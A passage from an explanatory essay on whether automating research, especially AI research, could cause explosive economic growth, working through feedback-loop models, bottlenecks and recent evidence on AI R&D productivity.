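If the two sides are equal, the ratio stays constant and both formulas give the same answer. The table shows some cases with β, μ and ν all equal to 0.5, starting from an economy where both inputs grow at 2 percent.

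| Growth of incremental input (x) | Growth of radical input (y) | Growth of knowledge | Growth of opportunity | Opportunity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | Constant |
| 20% | 2% | 2% | −16% | Falls |
| 2% | 20% | 8% | 14% | Rises |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Constant |

In the second row, AI makes incremental input grow ten times as fast, but long-run growth doesn't change. Opportunity halves about every four years, so each unit of research effort yields less and less.

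Speeding up radical research alone raises growth from 2 to 8 percent. Speeding up incremental research as well adds another 12 percentage points, because incremental research now has plenty of unused opportunities. The value of automating one kind of research therefore depends on how much of the other kind is already going on.

Faster incremental research still makes the economy richer, because it uses up the backlog of reachable ideas sooner. The size of this gain depends on the initial opportunity ratio. In Growiec and Schumacher's calibrated market economy the ratio is about 0.045, so using the whole backlog would add about 4.5 percent to knowledge, or about seven months of growth at the calibration's rate of 7.5 percent a year. The extra knowledge would also help radical research. With the calibration's ν of 0.9, the knowledge stock would eventually be about 55 percent larger than otherwise,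 but half of the gain beyond the first 4.5 percent would take roughly 90 years to arrive.

The real backlog could be much larger, because the figure of 0.045 depends on arbitrary constants. With the published planner's ratio of 0.35, using up the backlog would add 35 percent to knowledge. AI could then produce a few years of rapid progress without changing the long-run growth rate.

### When knowledge produces its own research input

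So far x and y have come from outside the model. But better technology can increase research input, for example by making computers cheaper or AI researchers more capable. Suppose both research inputs are proportional to A^θ, where θ (theta) is now the percentage by which each rises when knowledge rises by 1 percent.

If μ is at least as large as ν, radical research again sets the pace in the long run, and the yearly addition to knowledge is proportional to:

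A^(βθ + ν)

If this exponent is exactly 1, knowledge grows by a constant percentage. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates, which is explosive growth. The condition is therefore:

βθ > 1 − ν

If μ is smaller than ν, opportunity grows faster than knowledge. Dividing the model's equation for B by its equation for A, and ignoring the small outflow of opportunity, shows that B becomes proportional to A^((1+ν)/(1+μ)). Putting this into the equation for incremental research changes the condition to:

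βθ > (1 − μν) / (1 + μ)

Both conditions describe the same loop. With β, μ and ν at 0.5, a permanent 1 percent rise in research input eventually raises the knowledge stock by 1 percent, which then raises research input by another θ percent. If θ is 0.8, successive rounds add 1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on, so the total effect is limited. If θ is 1.2, each round adds more than the one before.

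The next table uses the same exponents to compare two economies, one where a source outside the loop, such as population growth, adds 2 percent a year to research input and one with no such source.

| θ | Long-run growth with 2% outside growth | Long-run growth with no outside growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Fades towards zero |
| 0.5 | 4% | Fades towards zero |
| 0.8 | 10% | Fades towards zero |
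| 1 | Keeps rising | Constant |
| 1.2 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

A feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth can still multiply growth fivefold, but only while something else keeps adding to research input. Without that addition, growth is steady only if θ is exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason to expect that value.

Explosive growth can also build very slowly. In the last row with no outside growth, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1, so knowledge has to increase about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, this doubling takes 250 years. Knowledge becomes infinite in the equations after 500 years, which economists call a singularity. In general, the time to the singularity is 1/(k × g), where g is the initial growth rate and k is the amount by which the exponent on A exceeds 1. With θ = 2, k is 0.5 and the time falls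 to 100 years.

The thresholds change a great deal if machines supply only one kind of research and human input to the other stays fixed.

| μ | ν | βθ needed if machines do both kinds | βθ needed if machines do only radical research | If machines do only incremental research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.05 | Never explosive |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Never explosive |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 | Never explosive |

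The last column follows from the fact that knowledge cannot outgrow the hull. If people do all the radical research and ν is below 1, the hull cannot grow explosively, and neither can knowledge, however quickly machines fill the hull. Automating only radical research can produce an explosion, but the feedback has to be much stronger, because a fixed number of people must turn the new opportunities into knowledge.

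If machines do both kinds of research, past growth rates provide a rough test that doesn't require estimating μ or ν. Suppose people spend a fixed share of income on research machines whose price doesn't change. Research input then rises in proportion to income. If the economy was on a balanced growth path, the strength of the loop equals the past growth rate of income per person divided by the past growth rate of research input.

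In Growiec and Schumacher's calibration, income per person grows at 1.7 percent a year and research input at 1.5 percent, which gives the loop a strength of 1.13. Growth in this economy would explode if machines replaced its researchers. But measured American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year while income per person grew by about 2 percent, which gives a strength of less than 0.5. On these figures, spending more on research as incomes rise would not be enough to cause an explosion. Research machines would also have to become much cheaper or more capable as technology improves, which may be happening with AI.

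### Feedback between sectors

Feedback of this kind is not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Growth didn't explode as a result, so a feedback loop isn't sufficient for explosive growth unless it is strong enough.

The strength of the feedback is harder to work out when several fields help each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The paper measures each of these effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another, and puts the elasticities into a matrix. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue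 exceeds one.

The table uses an invented two-sector example to show what the eigenvalue measures. Each number is the percentage improvement that a 1 percent improvement in one technology produces in the next round of research, after diminishing returns.

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Improvement in hardware | 0.4% | 0.5% |

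Neither sector can sustain progress alone, because a 1 percent improvement leads to a further improvement of only 0.8 percent in software and 0.5 percent in hardware. But if both improve by 1 percent, software improves in the next round by 1.2 percent (0.8 from software and 0.4 from hardware) and hardware by 0.9 percent (0.4 from software and 0.5 from hardware). In the round after that, software improves by 1.32 percent and hardware by 0.93 percent. The gains eventually grow by about 8 percent each round, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.08, and growth is explosive.

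If both cross-effects were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the eigenvalue would be 0.985 and progress would fade. If better software did nothing for hardware, the eigenvalue would be 0.8, however much hardware helped software, because the sectors would not reinforce each other. An estimate for one sector alone can therefore miss an explosion that arises from the links between sectors.

Davidson and colleagues also include a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. They find that the two loops together can overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

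The formula for the time to a singularity helps explain how it could be so close, though it applies to a single stock of knowledge and is only a rough guide to a model with several. For a singularity in six years, k × g must be about 0.17. In an economy that starts at 2 percent growth, k would have to be above 8, far stronger feedback than in any of the examples so far. If the technology is already improving by 50 percent a year, k needs to be only 0.33. The short time therefore depends heavily on the fast progress of AI software, and the same degree of automation would take much longer to have this effect in a slow-moving field.

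The six-year figure assumes a certain amount of automation, so it is not a forecast of when a singularity will happen. Someone who doubts that AI can soon do all software research can accept the model and still reject its conclusion about the near future. The result also depends on how quickly automation spreads. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI cannot yet do don't prevent the explosion, as long as AI takes them over fast enough.

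The two-stock model suggests another condition, that complete automation of software research must include radical research. An AI that only improved known methods would fill the hull, and further progress would then depend on people enlarging it. Discoveries in other sectors could help by opening up new work in software, but people would still be doing most of the research in those sectors.

### Why some models find no explosion

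Almeida and colleagues were much more sceptical in January 2024. They simulated three models with American data and concluded that an explosion in economic growth would require very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values.

Their main model has a loop between two kinds of knowledge. AI knowledge makes ordinary researchers more productive, and ordinary knowledge makes AI researchers more productive. The growth rates are:

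growth of ordinary knowledge = (AI knowledge × researchers)^0.8 / (ordinary knowledge)^3.1

growth of AI knowledge = (ordinary knowledge × researchers)^0.8 / (AI knowledge)^0.4

The exponents 3.1 and 0.4 measure how much harder ideas become to find as each kind of knowledge accumulates. Almeida and colleagues took them from Bloom and colleagues' results for the whole economy and for semiconductors. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, ordinary knowledge eventually grows at a steady 1.6 percent a year and AI knowledge at 5.2 percent.

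This is also a two-sector network, so the eigenvalue test applies. In the long run, 1 percent more AI knowledge raises ordinary knowledge by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26 percent, and 1 percent more ordinary knowledge raises AI knowledge by 0.8/0.4, or 2 percent. A 1 percent increase in either kind of knowledge therefore feeds back as a further increase of 0.52 percent. Because this is less than 1 percent, growth cannot explode. Almeida and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues thus agree on the mathematics of feedback and differ mainly over how strong the links are and what AI can do.

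In Almeida and colleagues' model, growth explodes whenever the product of the two difficulty exponents is less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This can happen even if both exponents are positive, meaning that ideas are getting harder to find in both sectors, although in the three explosive scenarios they simulate, ideas become easier to find in at least one. With exponents of 3.1 and 0.4, the product is 1.24, well above the threshold. But Bloom and colleagues' transistor figures imply an exponent of about 0.2 instead of 0.4, which lowers the product to 0.62, just inside the explosive range. Their figures also fit an exponent of 3.4 instead of 3.1 for the whole economy, which would put the product at 0.68, just outside the range. These parameters are too uncertain to rule out an explosion, though one so close to the boundary would be extremely slow.

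Some of the predicted declines are also mistaken. Almeida and colleagues report that when the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, ordinary knowledge shrinks by 1.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 5.2 percent. Their equations can't produce this, because the right-hand sides are always positive, so knowledge never shrinks. Instead, growth slows towards zero and knowledge approaches a ceiling, as in Jones's model when research input shrinks.

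Growth can boom temporarily without becoming explosive. Using the US Census Bureau's population projections, Almeida and colleagues find that AI knowledge grows extremely fast at first, then slows within about ten years. At the end of the century, AI knowledge is still growing at 9 percent a year and ordinary knowledge at 2.6 percent. A decade of very rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence of explosive growth.

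In another of their models, AI helps researchers make better use of past knowledge, and how much it helps depends on the ratio of AI knowledge to ordinary knowledge. AI cannot cause explosive growth in this model, because its help makes ordinary knowledge grow faster, which brings the ratio back down until it settles at a constant.

In all three models AI helps researchers but never replaces them, so population growth remains decisive in most scenarios. Almeida and colleagues accept that economic growth would explode if AI could replace all human labour, but they dismiss this possibility as science fiction. The 2026 results in mathematics make that dismissal much less convincing, although solving famous problems is still far from replacing all human labour.

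They also discuss a formula of Jones's that allows for partial replacement. If machines do a share a of research tasks, and the stock of machines grows with the economy, the long-run growth rate of knowledge is:

g = n / (1 − φ − a)

Here n is population growth and φ is the spillover exponent from the one-stock model. The table shows the results for n = 1 percent.

| Share of research tasks automated | Growth if φ = 0.34 | Growth if φ = −2.1 |
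|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.38% |
| 66% or more | Explosive | 0.41% or more |
| 100% | Explosive | 0.48% |

The value of φ matters more than the degree of automation. If φ is 0.34, automating two thirds of research tasks is enough for a growth explosion. If φ is −2.1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, automating all of them raises growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. The −2.1 figure is an average for the whole economy, so it could be a poor guide to AI research, where the same amount of effort has produced much faster progress.

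### Partial and full automation

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, argue that the crucial question is whether machines will be able to do every essential task. They divide the inputs to production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Hardware includes muscles, machines and computers, while software includes human thinking and computer programs. More of one cannot make up for a lack of the other, but within each group machines may be able to replace people.

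This division leads to several possible futures. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, adds the case in which old knowledge gradually disappears or becomes obsolete.

| Can machines do all essential thinking? | Further condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| No | Weak spillovers from past ideas, and knowledge decays | Stops |
| No | Weak spillovers, but no decay | Slows forever without stopping |
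| No | Strong spillovers | Steady, at about 2–3% a year |
| Yes | Present kinds of computer | Equal to the growth of computing power |
| Yes | A new and far more productive kind of programmable hardware | Accelerates again, possibly to a singularity |

If even one essential mental task requires a person, human thinking remains the bottleneck, however good the software becomes. If machines can do every such task, programs can be copied onto all available computers at almost no cost, so computing power becomes the scarce input.

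Growiec and colleagues expect full automation and suggest that it could raise growth to 20–30 percent a year. They get this figure by assuming that computing power keeps growing as fast as it has under Moore's law, not from the model itself. According to *Industry 4.0?*, growth under full automation equals the share of output that people invest, multiplied by the yearly output of each dollar's worth of hardware, minus the rate at which hardware wears out. If people invest a quarter of output and 5 percent of hardware wears out each year, growth of 25 percent requires each dollar's worth of hardware to produce $1.20 of output a year. If it produces only 40 cents, growth is 5 percent.

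In this framework, once automation is complete, output keeps growing even if ideas become much harder to find and accumulate more slowly than hardware, because the economy keeps building more machines. In the two-stock model, knowledge is the only source of growth, so growth stops if nobody creates new opportunities. The two models differ on whether an economy can keep growing by building more of what it already knows how to build. Growiec and colleagues assume that energy and raw materials never run short, which makes this kind of growth much easier.

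They don't expect full automation alone to cause a singularity, because they assume ideas improve only instructions. A more efficient computer counts as more hardware, and physics limits how little energy a computation can use. They acknowledge that growth would be explosive if ideas could improve hardware without limit. However, a distant physical limit would still allow several years of accelerating growth, so it is consistent with the six-year simulation.

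Their data suggest that automation was only partial before the recent advances in AI. They estimate that digital software in the United States grew by 4.8 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, and human cognitive work by 2.8 percent. They chose parameters that match broad facts about growth and wages, and that make software and human thinking poor substitutes. These parameters imply that an unlimited supply of software around the middle of the period would have raised American output by only about 12 percent if nothing else had changed. The parameters only roughly fit a few averages, and the data end before large language models came into wide use, but they indicate how much would have to change for full automation to be possible.

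An explosion may not require complete automation, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with a fixed number of people and computers. The share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. Growth can still explode if that share shrinks fast enough, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. In Growiec and colleagues' model, by contrast, the bottleneck is permanent because the tasks that need a person stay the same.

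Tadepalli finds that AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research each computer produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that require people eventually limit research overall. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power must be spread across more and more tasks.

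The weaker of the two effects determines whether growth explodes in the long run. For growth to explode, doubling the total research done so far must more than double the amount of research that each effect allows. In Tadepalli's simulations with recent data on AI progress, both effects meet this condition in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency is usually the weaker one.

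## Limits outside idea generation, and how strong the feedback is now

Tadepalli's simulations cover only the thinking that research requires. They leave out the computing power that AI developers need to run experiments and train new models, so they can't show whether a shortage of it would prevent an explosion. In other fields, researchers also have to build equipment, run trials and wait for results, which would take time even with unlimited automated thinking.

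### When the slowest step sets the pace

Suppose a research project has ten steps that take a month each, and no step can start before the previous one ends. If AI makes nine of the steps instant, the project takes one month instead of ten. Better AI cannot speed it up any further without shortening the remaining step.

In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the speed of the whole project rises by a factor of:

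1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | No limit on AI's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Economists call a step that holds back the others a weak link. Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work helps far more than making it even faster.

The limit applies to how long one project takes. A laboratory with enough money could run ten projects at once and finish ten times as many a year. But if each project builds on the results of the last, the time each one takes determines how fast knowledge advances.

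In practice, tasks can often partly replace one another. For example, a team with very cheap computer simulations may need fewer laboratory tests. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The next table applies his formula to a team whose machines can do 90 percent of tasks and initially cost as much as people for the same work. With strict bottlenecks, research output equals the output of the task with the least output. With moderate bottlenecks, it is the harmonic mean of all the tasks' outputs, so extra work on one task partly makes up for a shortage of another.

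| Improvement in machines | Speed-up with strict bottlenecks | Speed-up with moderate bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 100-fold | 9.2 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

The tenfold limit therefore holds only if tasks cannot replace one another at all. With moderate bottlenecks, there is still a limit, but it is much higher.

Benjamin Jones also derives a rule for small improvements. If machines get 1 percent better, progress speeds up by 1 percent multiplied by their share of research spending. In a laboratory that spends 20 percent of its budget on machines, the gain is 0.2 percent. As machines improve, the laboratory moves money to the tasks that only people can do, so each further improvement helps less. This may be why computers have surpassed people at arithmetic by enormous factors but have sped up research far less. Automating more tasks has the opposite effect,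 making each further improvement help more.

### Experiments and checking

Computing power for experiments is a likely weak link in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If computing accounts for the other two thirds, and labour and computing can't replace each other, free labour would raise research output per dollar by at most 50 percent.

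Better researchers can get more from each experiment, so labour can probably replace some computing, but nobody knows how much. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

Researchers also have to find out which results are correct. As in Weitzman's model, more candidate ideas are of little use if people can't process them. Automated tests help, but they can miss important faults. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed such tests, so someone still has to read every change to find the acceptable ones.

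Mathematics is an easier case, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. That probably helps explain why AI has advanced so fast there. No comparable program can certify that a drug is safe or that a training method will still work in a model a thousand times larger.

### How many researchers can work at once

Once AI can do research, the number of researchers can grow as fast as the computing power available to run them. The idea production function sets no upper limit on the benefit of adding researchers. With λ = 0.75, a millionfold increase in research input makes discovery about 32,000 times as fast.

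Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

In Trammell's model, the effective research input is the smaller of the research input itself and the amount that people or machines can usefully employ at once. If a laboratory can coordinate only 10,000 AI agents, a million agents achieve no more than 10,000 would. Better tools raise this limit. An accurate simulator of a factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

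One limit is the time experiments take. If a training experiment lasts a week and its design depends on the previous result, ten rounds take ten weeks, however many chips the laboratory owns. The laboratory could avoid the wait by testing every sequence of choices at once, but with ten options in each round there are 10 billion sequences. Faster chips would shorten each round, but more chips of the same speed might not.

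Coordination is also difficult, because agents have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one AI model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. But AI agents can share code and experimental records immediately, and a new copy doesn't need years of training. Replacing people with AI could therefore produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together.

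The long-run result depends on how quickly this capacity keeps growing. The table covers cases where the conventional model would predict explosive growth.

| Growth of the capacity for parallel research | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | Explosive growth, as in the conventional model |
| Slower than research input, but faster than technology itself | Explosive growth, but later |
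| Only fast enough for steady growth | Growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to employ them, so past growth provides little evidence about this capacity. One possible experiment is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and see when extra agents stop helping. Without a fixed time, experimenters couldn't distinguish the limits of parallel work from ideas getting harder to find.

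### Whether automation can reach the slow tasks in time

One reply to the weak-links argument is that AI may keep taking over the slow tasks, which would keep raising the limit. With strict bottlenecks, halving the share of tasks that need a person doubles the limit. Tadepalli allows tasks to partly replace one another, and with the calibrated values, halving that share raises the limit almost sixfold.

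To estimate how fast AI is taking over research tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every four to seven months. In Tadepalli's central estimate, doubling all the research done so far would raise the limit set by human-only tasks about elevenfold and the supply of automated research labour about 2.1-fold. Both figures exceed two, so growth would be explosive, but the figure for automated labour is only just above two, and the uncertainty is large enough that either figure could be below it.

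This reply is good where a task is slow because people do it, but much weaker where the work itself takes time. An AI that can do a month of programming in an hour does not shorten a month-long training run. Tadepalli's estimate also depends on an assumption about how common very long tasks are, because it converts a time horizon into a share of all research tasks.

### The strength of the feedback in AI development

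Feedback should be most direct in AI development, because developers can use each new model to help build the next. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress without more researchers or computing power from outside. For a single loop, the eigenvalue condition requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large.

One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure AI capability. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. According to the estimate, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

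The calculation starts with a 1 percent improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need about 1 percent less computing to train a model of a given capability, and traces its effects around the loop. In past data, doubling the computing used for training added about 4.5 points to a model's score, so 1 percent more computing added about 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as the computing they save, so a 1 percent improvement in efficiency would also add about 0.065 points.

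The extra 0.065 points must then lead to enough research to improve efficiency by another 1 percent. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1 percent improvement in efficiency takes about 1 percent more research effort. Each 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by about 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points.

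On these figures, each improvement leads to another that is only 56 percent as large. For the loop to sustain itself, engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points. But even this weaker loop would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback, given the same growth in people and computing.

The reported fourfold gain is the weakest input to the 9 percent figure. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely to be too high. It also comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and describes engineers' productivity, although research also needs computing. In METR's survey of technical workers, the reported gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain would lower the 9 percent figure to about 4 percent. There is also evidence that the gain is substantial. Anthropic's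 engineers merge about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa argues in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

A recent increase may also not show up in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average for those points would be 19 percent, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising. They cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude models released in 2025 did better than people 50 percent of the time and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time.

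The least certain input to the 15 percent threshold is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the inputs.

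| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Required gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the estimated 9 percent is already above the threshold. But the threshold is higher if research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. It may be, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI development is on.

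The same uncertainty, about how fast efficiency improves, has the largest effect on Tadepalli's results. Growth explodes in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

Part of the past growth in efficiency may also have depended on growing computing power. Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so their benefits would stop growing if computing power stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this weakens the feedback, but probably only a little, because AI companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power does not grow enough in that time to distort the result much. This is a guess about how companies work, and Davidson asks them to publish the data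 that would test it.

Better data may also matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with publicly known methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models are similar, the feedback depends heavily on whether AI can keep producing better training material. Removing poor text from a dataset may be a one-time gain, but AI could keep designing new exercises for later models. The experiment used fairly easy tests and far less computing than companies use for their best models, so the proportions could differ for those models.

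### Recent evidence on diminishing returns

Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

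This is striking because each further fall in loss normally takes more computing than the last, so diminishing returns alone would have slowed the decline. But a loss curve doesn't show how much computing and research went into each model, so we can't tell from it whether research productivity rose.

A plausible explanation for quick gains at OpenAI requires no feedback from AI. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have made quick gains by using computing power it had not yet applied to pretraining. gw argues that this should be the default explanation, but does not claim that it is definitely what happened.

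In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That fits gw's account. If the recent gains came from a backlog of human ideas and unused computing, they should slow once OpenAI has used up both. Feedback from AI will become a more likely explanation if loss keeps falling as fast without an unusually large increase in computing or staff.

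The measurement has problems too. The test sample is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, which can affect the scores. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

Much of AI progress also doesn't show up in loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a record of Anthropic's loss, which also falls over time. But he warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared publicly downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models. The sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss therefore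 doesn't mean that its models are improving seven times as fast overall.

Other measures of capability had already accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of this in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People developed that approach, so an acceleration can come from a human discovery that opens up new work, not just from AI improving itself. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that METR's later tests also found rapid progress in the abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

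More direct evidence of diminishing returns comes from spending more on the same agent. Cunningham and colleagues report METR's results from the public contest to train a small language model faster. Each 1 percent of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress levels off after a few thousand dollars per run, as the apple-picking model predicts.

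The contest is a reasonable guide to some real research, because developers of large models such as Kimi K2 have adopted Muon, a method that came out of it. But as METR (2026) warns, agents may have seen relevant ideas during training, so their successes can exaggerate how much they discover for themselves.

### Why faster AI progress may not spread

Progress in AI software could accelerate without a similar acceleration in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback loop to work. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

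The feedback could still spread to other fields. For instance, an AI system working on a narrow benchmark might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help where data are scarce. But that would be a further discovery, which the strength of the original loop doesn't guarantee.

In medicine, testing takes much of the time. Benjamin Jones describes how researchers developing a cancer drug identify a mutation, study the protein it affects and look for a compound that blocks the harmful process. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. If design took four years and testing took six, instant design would shorten the project from ten years to six. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If the share of drugs that pass their trials rose from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, although testing each one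 would still take six years.

Energy has a different delay, because a better power plant design produces nothing until someone builds it. If a country replaces 4 percent of its power plants each year, a better type will make up only 40 percent of them after ten years. AI might speed up construction, but permits and local opposition can still hold it back. Local opposition already affects AI itself, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

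Output per person depends on many industries, so the weak-links argument applies again. If software accounts for 5 percent of spending and cannot replace anything else, making it free would raise total output by only about 5 percent. The gain would be much larger if AI could also do the work of other industries, but that requires broad capabilities.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. They may be poor at forecasting a technology that is improving this quickly, but their answers about the past show that AI can become much more capable without having much measured effect on business.
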